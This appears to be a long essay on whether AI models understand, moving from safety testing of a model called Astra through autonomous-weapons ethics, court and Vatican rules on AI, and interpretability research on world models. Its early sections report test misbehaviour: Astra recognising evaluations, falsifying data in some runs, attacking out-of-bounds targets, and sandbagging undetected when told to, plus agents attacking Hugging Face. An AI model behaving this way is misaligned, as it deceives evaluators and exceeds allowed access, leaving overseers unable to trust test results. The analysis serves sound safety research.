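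METR pointed readers to both its original review and an updated one because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. This resembles a practice Clymer and colleagues recommend, in which someone writes a "risk case" against the system and a reviewer weighs it against the developer's safety case. As an outsider with access to unpublished evidence, METR was able to accept the conclusion but reject the argument for it, which someone who had read only the report could hardly have done.

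In one of OpenAI's more direct tests, a model has to find the cause of 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78 per cent. OpenAI says this is below its threshold for High, and that Astra does not reach High in AI self-improvement overall. But the company had already replaced an earlier set of tests, partly because models were getting close to full marks on one of them. With Astra already at 78 per cent, the bug test may soon need replacing too.

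### Whether tests make models look too capable

The philosopher Bruce Rushing objects that people read too much into models' results in behavioural tests. A model may get an answer right from memory or from a clue in the set-up, and testers may then credit it with an ability that a person would need to give the same answer.

Some test results from 2026 may have overstated what Astra could do. Its perfect score on the public hacking exercises came partly from memory, and early versions of it found the label in the biology files. Such errors matter because OpenAI expects its safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including the work of people who defend networks. If the tests exaggerated the danger, the safeguards would hinder those people needlessly.

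The objection does little to defend an inability argument, though. If test scores are only loosely connected to real abilities, then failures are weaker evidence as well as successes, and an inability argument relies on failures.

Some of the evidence on hacking also comes from outside tests. The two flaws that Astra discovered were in real software, and OpenAI reported them to the maintainers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July obtained real data from the company, so their ability to do this was not overestimated, even if they understood nothing.

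### When a model recognises a test

All these arguments assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. But a model with evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that it is being tested, might behave differently. A system with no representation of its own situation could not tell a test from ordinary use, so anyone who believes that language models lack such representations has no reason to worry about this. In that sense, much safety testing has implicitly relied on the premise that models lack understanding.

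Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI gave Astra 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had earlier given to other models, using a simulator in place of the real computer systems. Astra expressed suspicion that it was being tested in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models that originally did the tasks expressed the same suspicion 0.76 per cent of the time, although their work was real.

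The rates were far higher in tests for deception and sabotage. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of scheming, ran Astra in six such settings. At high reasoning effort, mentions of being tested appeared in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's rate at maximum effort was 50.6 per cent.

In one of Apollo's settings, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for its work, and it does not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's character, good or bad, because Astra so often recognised the tests.

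A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety the more often a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose that a model would misbehave in one of every ten tempting situations if it thought nobody was testing it, and never if it thought somebody was. If it never recognised a test, it would have a 12 per cent chance of passing 20 of them, so a clean record would count heavily in its favour. If it had a 50 per cent chance of recognising each test, its chance of passing them all would rise to 36 per cent. If it recognised every test, it would be certain to pass, and the clean record would be worthless. Running more tests would help in the middle case, unless the tempting situations were the ones that the model recognised as tests.

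OpenAI has partial evidence that Astra's good behaviour in tests did not come from suspecting that it was being tested. In simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged about half as many serious actions by Astra as by GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI looked only at tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer. If suspicion had been producing the good behaviour, the gap should have shrunk. But this comparison covers only suspicions that the models wrote down, and Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Models may therefore recognise more tests than they mention.

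Astra also behaved quite differently in two tests based on recent incidents. In the first, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and placed a tempting but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the target in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. In the second, AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly put the internet out of bounds, it still attacked them in 2 of 500. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

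Bad behaviour is also harder to interpret when a model suspects a test. Astra often considered whether AISI's network was a simulation, and sometimes noticed real errors in it. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do in a real network. AISI is running more experiments to find out. It also notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. A model that attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation could still do real damage if it mistakes a real network for one.

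Evaluation awareness weakens some safety arguments more than others. A model trying to score high has no reason to hide an ability, so a hacking test can measure that ability correctly even if the model recognizes the test. The danger is a model that fails on purpose, which OpenAI found Astra could do without its monitors detecting it, although only when testers told it to. Training the model directly on the task makes an ability harder to conceal, which is another reason to require that step. OpenAI counts refusals as successes, but testers can't do the same with deliberate failures because they can't tell which failures are deliberate.

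A trustworthiness argument has less protection, because it consists largely of good behaviour that testers have observed. A developer could change what a model believes and see whether its behaviour changes too, as Højmark and colleagues did in their study of reward-seeking. Otherwise, it has to make its tests harder to distinguish from real work. OpenAI checked its coding simulator by showing GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asking it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected for a perfect imitation. That result was for ordinary office tasks, which a company can copy from its own records, but nobody has a comparable set of real catastrophes to copy.

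## Rules that keep decisions with people because machines do not understand

Better models undermine some cautionary arguments as well as inability arguments. If a court keeps decisions with people only because machines judge badly, it loses that reason once machines judge well. Other reasons for keeping decisions with people would hold however good the machines became. Philosophers have worked out the difference between these two kinds of reasons most fully for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike.

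### Objections to autonomous weapons

The law of war has two rules that critics think machines cannot follow. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attackers expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. No formula exists for comparing civilian harm with military advantage, so a commander has to weigh them case by case.

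In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School argued that fully autonomous weapons would fail at both. They imagined a frightened mother running after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could see that she was afraid and the children were playing, while a machine might register only someone running towards it and two armed people.

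This objection is contingent on how good the machines are. A current model that can describe photographs might well recognise the toy guns in good light, but we would have to test whether it could do so in smoke, with an enemy trying to fool it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, because they need not protect themselves and do not panic or take revenge. If he is right, someone who has only this objection will eventually have to favour the weapons.

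*Killer Robots* (Robert Sparrow, 2007) raises an objection in principle, one that would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Suppose a weapon chooses its own target and does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmer did not choose the target, the commander could not have predicted it, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow thinks nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can answer for the deaths. Bender's complaint that generated text has no one behind it is also an objection in principle.

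Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser add two more arguments in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, and that it takes abilities no machine could have, such as moral imagination. The second is that even if a machine's choices were as good as the best human's or better, it would not make them for the right reasons. They compare it to a racist who joins the army in a just war to kill members of a group he hates. They argue that there is something wrong with sending him, even if he shoots only legitimate targets.

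### Replies to the objections in principle

A commander who releases a weapon knowing that it sometimes errs has made a decision, and the law can hold her responsible for it. Sparrow considered this reply and thought it unfair to blame her for the weapon's choices, which she could not control. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), answer that responsibility is the wrong test. They ask whether using a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly, think that using some autonomous weapons would, and want public regulation of how companies design them. Their reply is strong for weapons with a known error rate but weaker for a weapon whose errors nobody can estimate, because then nobody knows what risk the commander accepted.

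The claim that moral judgement can't be reduced to rules applies most strongly to machines that follow rules people wrote. A language model learns from examples, so the claim alone no longer settles what such a model can do. Purves and colleagues would have to rely on the abilities they say machines lack, and at least some of those seem testable.

The philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon have argued that acting for bad reasons usually reflects on the person and doesn't make the act itself wrong. On that view, the racist soldier is a bad man, but his shots are permissible. One could also object that a missile has no reasons of its own, and that only the reasons of the people who launch it matter. Purves and colleagues could reply that a missile, unlike an autonomous weapon, doesn't choose its target. But they claim only that the weapon's decisions would be deficient in one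 respect, and saving enough civilian lives could presumably outweigh that.

An objection in principle can still depend on the premise that machines lack understanding. This one assumes that machines cannot respond to moral considerations, so it would not apply to a machine that could. The experiments on reward-seeking suggest that a machine might behave well only while it expects a reward. Like the soldier, a weapon that spared civilians because it expected a good score would be acting for the wrong reason. It might also stop sparing them once it believed that nobody was scoring. This practical danger matters even to someone who thinks motives don't affect whether an act is permissible.

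The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and that they also ban using autonomous weapons against people. The first ban would stop applying to a weapon that became predictable, which seems right. The second rests partly on the law's protection of civilians and partly on an ethical objection to leaving life-and-death decisions to machines, so better machines would remove only some of the reasons for it.

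### What the judiciary tells judges about chatbots

The judiciary of England and Wales advises its judges and their staff in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). The version now in force, which the immigration-law site EIN reproduces in *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence*, dates from 31 October 2025. Its reasons are a mixture:

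| Advice | Reason the judiciary gives | If models understood the law |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid using chatbots for legal analysis | "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning" | The reason goes |
| Avoid using them to find law you cannot verify | They give the likeliest words, which may be inaccurate, and they invent cases | The reason weakens, though a model that understands can still make mistakes |
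| Put nothing confidential into a public chatbot | What you type could become public | The reason stays |
| Read the underlying documents | AI "cannot replace direct judicial engagement with evidence" | It stays if this describes a judge's duty, and goes if it means that AI misses things |
| Answer for whatever appears in your name | Judges are personally responsible for it | The reason stays |

The word "current" limits the first reason to the chatbots of autumn 2025, so a judge reading it in 2027 should want chatbots to be tested again. The judiciary's description of chatbots as predictors of likely words is less obviously out of date, but it fits a base model better than one that developers have trained further on checked answers.

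A year later the judiciary published a second document, the *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, in which it undertakes to use AI to "support but not replace" judicial decisions. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, according to Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. Scottish Legal News' *England* adds that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The judiciary justifies these limits by judicial independence, public confidence and the integrity of justice. None of these reasons assumes that models lack understanding, so the stated reasons for the rule against machine judgments would still apply if models understood the law perfectly. The advice against using chatbots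 for legal analysis would lose its stated basis in that case.

The judiciary has also piloted AI tools for tasks such as summarising documents and building chronologies, and measured how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed. The results could justify checking summaries less, but they have no bearing on who should give judgment.

### A judge who expects machines to be reliable

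Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, accepted that machines would become good at judging but still opposed imposing their judgments on people. He predicted that programs would decide many routine cases "as reliably as human judges" (Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*). In another speech that month, *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age*, he said they might already be that reliable. He thinks assessing personal injury damages is a likely early use, because it largely involves comparing a claim with earlier awards. An AI could do that in a couple of minutes, instead of the two years a claimant might wait for a judge.

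Vos's reasons for keeping human judges have shifted. In *What a difference a year makes* (2025), he gave three. Courts are the last resort, and after an appeal hardly anyone can correct their mistakes. Machines will arguably never fully imitate human empathy and insight. And a machine's judgments would reflect the thinking of one moment, so the law might stop developing with society.

The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because if nobody can correct a decision afterwards, a litigant has more reason to want whichever judge makes fewer mistakes. The point about empathy could stop applying as machines improve, although Vos doubts it ever will. Part of the third reason could also stop applying, since developers can retrain a model. The rest concerns who should decide how the law develops, which accuracy can't settle.

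By August 2026 Vos was relying mainly on the right, under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, to a hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), he argued that an AI can probably never be such a tribunal, though he acknowledged that some disagree. He would let people choose a machine's decision if they gave fully informed consent, and he thinks imposing one on them would require legislation. This argument doesn't depend on how well machines judge, but a legislature could greatly weaken it.

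Some of Vos's other reasons depend on people rather than machines. He says that humans need time to accept a decision, and that justice requires public confidence in the system as well as correct outcomes. A better model alone would not resolve these objections, but a change in public attitudes could. He thinks younger people are less hostile to machine judgments, and he notes that eBay resolves 60 million disputes a year, reportedly about 90 per cent of them with no human involved. Anyone sorting objections into contingent and principled should therefore ask what each contingent objection depends on, because the public could gain confidence in machine judgments before they become reliable, or long after.

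Vos is most worried about the line between a machine that advises a judge and one that decides. The American Arbitration Association now offers an AI arbitrator for some small construction disputes, with a human arbitrator reviewing each draft award. But if a judge faces 1,000 machine recommendations, Vos expects a lack of time and money to force the judge to approve them. At five minutes each, reading them would take more than two working weeks. The judge would formally remain fully accountable while exercising almost no judgement, and the better the machine became, the harder it would be to justify spending longer. Courts could test whether checking still works by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many the judges catch, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans.

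### Vatican teaching

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two of its departments, states the premise in both forms. The departments write that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which leaves room for later systems to do so. Elsewhere they deny without qualification that AI can think. They treat human intelligence as belonging to a whole person, with a body, relationships and an openness to truth and goodness. This definition of thinking excludes machines from the start, so no score on a reasoning test could count against the denial.

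Their practical rules mostly rest on a different claim, that only a human being is a moral agent, who chooses freely and accepts the consequences. In medicine, they conclude that decisions about a patient's treatment should "never be delegated to AI", based on the doctor's accountability, the patient's dignity and the need for informed consent. They also warn that replacing doctors with machines could deepen the loneliness of illness, which a study could test. The rule would keep its stated basis even if a model understood medicine better than any doctor. A critic who rejects the theology could still accept the rule on the ground that a patient should have somebody to hold to account. The critic could also reply that the rule does more harm than good to a patient who has no doctor within reach.

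The departments' supporting claim that AI systems ultimately pursue goals humans have assigned to them is harder to defend. They add, though, that people may lose control as systems learn more independently. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a good score in a way no human had assigned. If a system can acquire goals nobody gave it, it is harder to trace responsibility back to a person, and Sparrow's problem returns. The Vatican can still blame those who built or released the system, but for negligence rather than for choosing the harm.

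Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. On 30 October 2026 he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). This argument gets stronger as models improve, because a company can more plausibly blame a system that seems to know what it is doing. Leo also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He added that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to put familiar ethical principles into practice.

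None of those remarks relies on machines being incompetent, but "oversight" is a looser requirement than the rule for doctors. Someone can oversee a decision by checking it afterwards or by checking only a sample of decisions, and "never delegated" rules out both.

### Oversight that loosens in stages

Utah is trying the looser kind of rule. In a pilot that began there on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

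| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

This rule doesn't depend on whether the AI understands acne or patients. Supervision decreases as evidence accumulates, so a better model doesn't make the rule obsolete. The short list also limits the damage from a bad choice. The Vatican's departments would presumably object, whatever the results, from the 101st patient onwards, when the AI's decision takes effect before a physician has seen it.

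The scheme's weakness is that physicians can learn little about rare failures from a few hundred cases. If they find no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. A serious error that affected one patient in 1,000 would have a 61 per cent chance of not appearing among the first 500. A physician who then sampled 20 prescriptions a week would see it about once a year on average.

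The average can also hide who is at risk. Suppose that one patient in 200 takes another medicine that clashes with the treatment, and that the AI misses the clash one time in five. If it made no other mistakes, it would be right for 99.9 per cent of all patients but wrong for 20 per cent of those taking the other medicine. A regulator could test the AI on difficult cases and sample unusual patients more heavily.

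For acne cream, reviewing every case at first and fewer later seems reasonable, since most mistakes will be mild and a doctor can correct them. The same numbers would be far too small for sentencing or choosing targets, where one failure in 1,000 may put someone in prison for years or kill them. Even for acne, the 500 reviewed cases are evidence only about the version of the AI that handled them, so the count should start again whenever Nolla changes the model.

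## Whether language models contain world models

Bender, Gebru and their co-authors wrote in 2021 that language models produce text without a model of the world. LeCun says that almost none of today's agents can predict the consequences of their actions. Both claims are about the inside of a network, where researchers can record and change every number. Since 2022, researchers have found representations of the board state in small networks that learned board games, and encoded facts in large commercial models. They have also found networks that predict almost perfectly using a badly wrong model of the world, and others that encode a correct model but do not use it.

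### How a probe works, and how it can mislead

As a language model reads, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its hidden activity. The numbers carry no labels. To find out whether they encode some fact, such as whether a certain square on a game board is occupied, a researcher collects the hidden activity h for many inputs where she already knows the answer. She then fits a linear probe, which consists of a list of weights W and one extra number b:

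score = W·h + b

W·h means multiplying each number in h by the weight in the same position and adding up the results. If h is (3, 1), W is (0.5, −1) and b is −0.2, the score W·h + b is 1.5 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.3. A positive score means "occupied" and a negative one "not occupied". The researcher then tests the probe on inputs she did not use to fit it. If the probe still works, a single flat boundary separates the network's activity for occupied squares from its activity for unoccupied ones.

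A successful probe may still have detected something other than its intended target. A probe fitted on texts about politicians may detect politics, or people. A more complicated probe, such as a small neural network, can compute part of the answer itself. With hundreds of numbers to combine, a probe can often find a combination that tracks a fact the network never uses.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", propose criteria that deal with these problems. Suppose a world in state w produces an input x, and the network turns x into hidden activity f(x). Let φ(w) be a simplified description of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. The network contains a world model if there is a probe g for which

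g(f(x)) ≈ φ(w)

That is, reading the network's activity gives about the same answer as looking at the world. Both g and φ have to be simple, because otherwise almost any network would qualify. Li and colleagues then add conditions that exclude trivial cases:

| The model should be | Because otherwise | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | The fact may have been just as easy to read from the input | Try the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on a random transformation of it |
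| Emergent | The training task may have asked for the fact outright | See whether a simple function of the output gives the fact |
| Causal | The network may carry the fact without using it | Change the encoded fact and see whether the output changes to match |

A probe alone can't show whether a network's output depends on what the probe finds, so the last check is an intervention. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues studied a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews, and found one neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative reviews when they held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one.

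Li and colleagues also allow for local world models, which work only for certain inputs, and they suspect that nobody will find more than local ones in a general-purpose system. Their definition leaves out actions, so a network can meet it with a state representation and no transition model.

### The Othello experiments

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and all the trapped discs then change colour. A square that black took ten moves ago may have changed hands several times since, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

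*Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2022) trained a small GPT network to predict the next move in Othello from the preceding moves, written as "E3, D3, C5". The researchers gave it neither the board nor the rules. The network had eight layers, a 512-dimensional hidden state, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each playable square. They trained one version on computer-generated games of random legal moves and another on championship games. To rule out memorisation, they withheld from training every game that began with a particular opening, about a quarter of the possible games. The network still predicted legal moves in those games.

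Li and his co-authors then fitted a probe for each of the 64 squares to detect whether it was black, white or empty. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that linear probes made many errors, while probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7 per cent of squares wrong. Sceptics could object that the more powerful probes may have been computing a board state that the network itself did not represent. Similarly, an expert could pick out jet streams from the wind speeds in a climate simulation, but nobody would say that the simulation represents jet streams.

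Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg largely answered that objection in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They trained linear probes on the same network to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and the probes recovered the whole board almost perfectly. The labels matter because a disc is black if it belongs to the player to move on black's turn, or to the opponent on white's turn. No single weighted sum can capture that either-or condition, so a linear probe for "black" fails even when the network has all the information. Predicting legal moves doesn't require colours, since the rule is the same for both players.

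Both teams also altered the network's encoding of the board. The first changed a disc from black to white, and the second erased a disc that a player had already placed. In both cases the network proposed moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Kenneth Li compares the network to a crow that hears people call out their moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. Someone finds seeds on its perch laid out like the board and rearranges a few, and the crow's next call fits the new arrangement.

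Much like Bender and Koller's octopus, which knows only the messages on the cable, the network had only form to learn from, yet it built a representation of the board state and used it. It also meets the other criteria fairly well. The board can't be worked out by simply summing the moves, because what a disc captures depends on the discs already on the board, and the network's task was to produce moves, not a board.

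The result has limits even within the game. Nanda and colleagues found that the network relied less on its internal board towards the end of the game, when few empty squares remain and cruder rules may work as well. Other researchers found that it also uses many local rules, such as one that applies only when a player takes A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. When Beckmann and Queloz plotted the probes' directions, neighbouring squares lay next to each other, as on a real board. But the first team had seen a weaker version of this pattern in probes fitted to random transformations of the moves, so the probing method may have produced part of the pattern.

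Learning the Othello board does not seem to depend on one type of network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The models learned very similar features of the board, and a test that used no labelled examples matched those features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

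### Concepts, facts and principles in larger models

An Othello board, with 64 squares and no hidden information, is much simpler than the world, and an Othello network is far smaller than a commercial chatbot. To compare findings from such different systems, Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, and divide understanding into three tiers. Conceptual understanding means connecting different descriptions of one thing. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting things into facts and tracking how they change. Principled understanding means connecting many facts through one rule.

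The best-known evidence for the conceptual tier comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. The internal activity of such a model is a list of numbers that represents many more concepts than it has entries, so most individual numbers mean nothing by themselves. Anthropic researchers trained a second network to express this activity as a combination of a few features from a learned list of millions. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, and reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

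Some evidence for the second tier comes from how models recall facts. Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" by at least two routes. The words "plays" and "sport" raise the likelihood of every sport, while the name raises the likelihood of basketball and suppresses the alternatives. An earlier experiment by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas was closer to the Othello result, but used ordinary language. They gave a language model English descriptions of a series of actions in a restricted setting, and could read the resulting state from the model's internal activity well above chance, though far from perfectly.

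Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that Meta's open Llama-2 models encode places and dates in a way that lets linear probes recover a map and a timeline. Li and colleagues doubt that this meets their first condition. Texts tend to mention neighbouring cities together, so counts of which words appear near each other contain a rough map. The models may have just carried this map over from their training data.

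The objection is a good one about how training works. It matters less to the question of what a model can do, because a model could plan a route as well with an inherited map as with one it had worked out. The objection also weakens the sceptics' own case, because if word counts contain geographical information, a system that has learned "only statistics" may have learned a good deal about the world.

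The clearest example of principled understanding comes from a tiny network that learned to add numbers on a circle of 113 positions, so that 55 + 71 = 126 wraps round to 13. It began by memorising its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all the new ones right. Nanda and another group of colleagues found that it had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. For two numbers a and b, the score it gives each possible answer c is roughly

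score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over five values of k. For the correct answer, 13, a + b − c is exactly 113, so every term equals 1. For the wrong answer 14, the term with k = 1 is still 0.998, which is too close to tell the two apart. But a term with k = 50 would be about −0.94, so adding a few different values of k singles out the right answer. The network had replaced a table of cases with a rule that covers all of them.

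Larger models do arithmetic less elegantly. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of about 92 with a separate calculation that the answer ends in 5. Beckmann and Queloz call such a system a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which memorised text, crude shortcuts and general rules all run at once. The shortcuts can override the general rules. Researchers found a part of one model that checks whether an argument is logically valid, but the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits.

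Memorisation and reasoning can be partly separated in a network. One team removed the parts of a network that matter for only a few inputs. The network lost much of its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but kept most of its logical reasoning. So whether a model understands or memorises depends on the task, and a correct answer doesn't reveal which mechanism produced it.

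### Good predictions from a bad map

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and his co-workers trained a network on the routes of New York taxis. Its directions were almost always valid, but the street map they implied was incoherent, and the network failed when the researchers forced it to take detours.

A model can score well on a test of legal moves without tracking the state of the world. Suppose an agent on a short line of squares can step left, step right or stay put, but can't step off either end. Staying put is always legal, so a network that always answers "stay" never makes an illegal move, even if it has no record of the agent's position.

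In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position of each planet in ten million simulated solar systems. On systems it had not seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Newton's laws had generated every orbit, so the researchers asked whether the network had learned these laws.

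The researchers trained the network a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet, then had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force varied with cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

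Vafa and colleagues ran a related test on Othello. They retrained networks on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A network that uses board positions should treat two lists of moves alike if they lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) already trained on Othello scored 0.703, while a copy with no earlier training on the game scored 0.708.

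Another of their networks often drew the wrong board but still got the full set of legal moves right, apparently because it had kept only as much of the board as its task required. This fits the earlier Othello results, because a probe shows what a network encodes while playing, while the new test shows what it uses when learning something else. But the new test is closer to how people use general-purpose models, since they constantly give them new tasks.

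### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure on planets to choices in the experiment. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The tokens didn't encode which bins were adjacent, so the network had to learn in training that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it never learned this well. A linear probe could recover only about 86 per cent of the variation in position from its tokens. A network needs the distance between two objects to work out the force between them.

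Liu and colleagues gave their own networks plain coordinates and added a little noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The networks then learned a sensible model of the orbits, but which model they learned depended on how many earlier positions they were given. With 100 positions, a probe could recover the shape of the planet's ellipse, Johannes Kepler's description of an orbit, almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true.

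The reason lies in Newton's equations. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t+1) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−1) − GM(Δt)² · r(t)/|r(t)|³

where r is its position relative to the sun and GM measures the strength of the sun's pull. Two positions are enough to calculate this, but a network that can see no more than two has to work out the force. A network with a hundred positions can fit an ellipse and follow it round, and this gave better predictions.

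So a network that doesn't find Newton's law may still have found a real model of planetary motion, such as Kepler's ellipses, though ellipses would give wrong predictions if a second star passed by. However, Liu and colleagues simplified the task, so their result doesn't show that the 2025 network represented ellipses. They also probed their networks without intervening on them, so they haven't shown that the networks use the forces they encode.

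The two kinds of model are hard to tell apart on familiar cases, which is a practical problem for safety. A hospital or power company that tested a system on last year's records could get excellent results from a model that fails as soon as conditions change.

### Chess players that forget the board

An opponent trying to cause errors finds them much faster than ordinary testing does. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks of 86 million weights each, using different sets of games and different training methods. The networks trained on the most data made legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time. The researchers then had each network play black against a program that looked one move ahead and chose the legal move most likely to lead to an illegal reply.

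All of the networks made illegal moves against this opponent. One trained on ten million random games eventually did so in 97 per cent of its games, compared with 67 per cent against an opponent who moved at random. A network trained on 16 million human games seemed much more reliable, with a failure rate under 40 per cent, but the rate rose to 86 per cent when games began with 60 random moves, which led to positions far from those in human play. Some networks also became very unreliable after move 150, the length of the longest games in their training data, whereas a player who followed the board would not be affected by the number of moves already played.

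Probes could read the board from the networks' activity, but the networks seemed to make little use of it. When the program picked moves to make the probe misread the board, the network made fewer illegal moves than when the program picked moves to cause illegal ones directly. In the network trained on 16 million human games, only about 19 per cent of the illegal moves in this test would have been legal on the board that the probe read. In most cases, then, the network made an illegal move even though the correct board was available inside it.

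This seems to contradict the Othello interventions, but the two teams probed different layers. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, where a network is about to output its move and may no longer be using the board. The Othello probes also worked after four, five or six of eight layers. An intervention halfway through the chess networks would be a fairer comparison, though even a successful one would not change the failure rates.

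### Maps that a model builds and does not use

Board-game experiments test what a network learned in training, but an agent in an unfamiliar office or computer system also has to form a picture of its surroundings from what it reads there. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They placed ordinary words at random on a hidden grid, then gave a model a long list of the words in the order of a walk between neighbouring squares. As the list grew, the model's internal activity came to mirror the grid, with its representations of neighbouring words moving closer together.

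The researchers then gave each model examples of a simple rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked it to apply the rule to a new word. Four open models with between 4 billion and 27 billion weights mostly failed, reaching only about 40 per cent on the smaller grid. Some of them scored above 75 per cent when the researchers listed each word's coordinates, so those models could follow the rule. They had a representation of the grid but could not use it, and Lepori and colleagues call such a representation "inert".

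They also tested GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models scored almost perfectly once the researchers gave them the grid. All of these models came out in 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, September 2026) makes the failure look less fundamental. Performance improved in nine models from seven families when the prompt included up to 32 solved examples before the question. Each example had its own walk and its own arrangement of words, so the model could not copy an answer.

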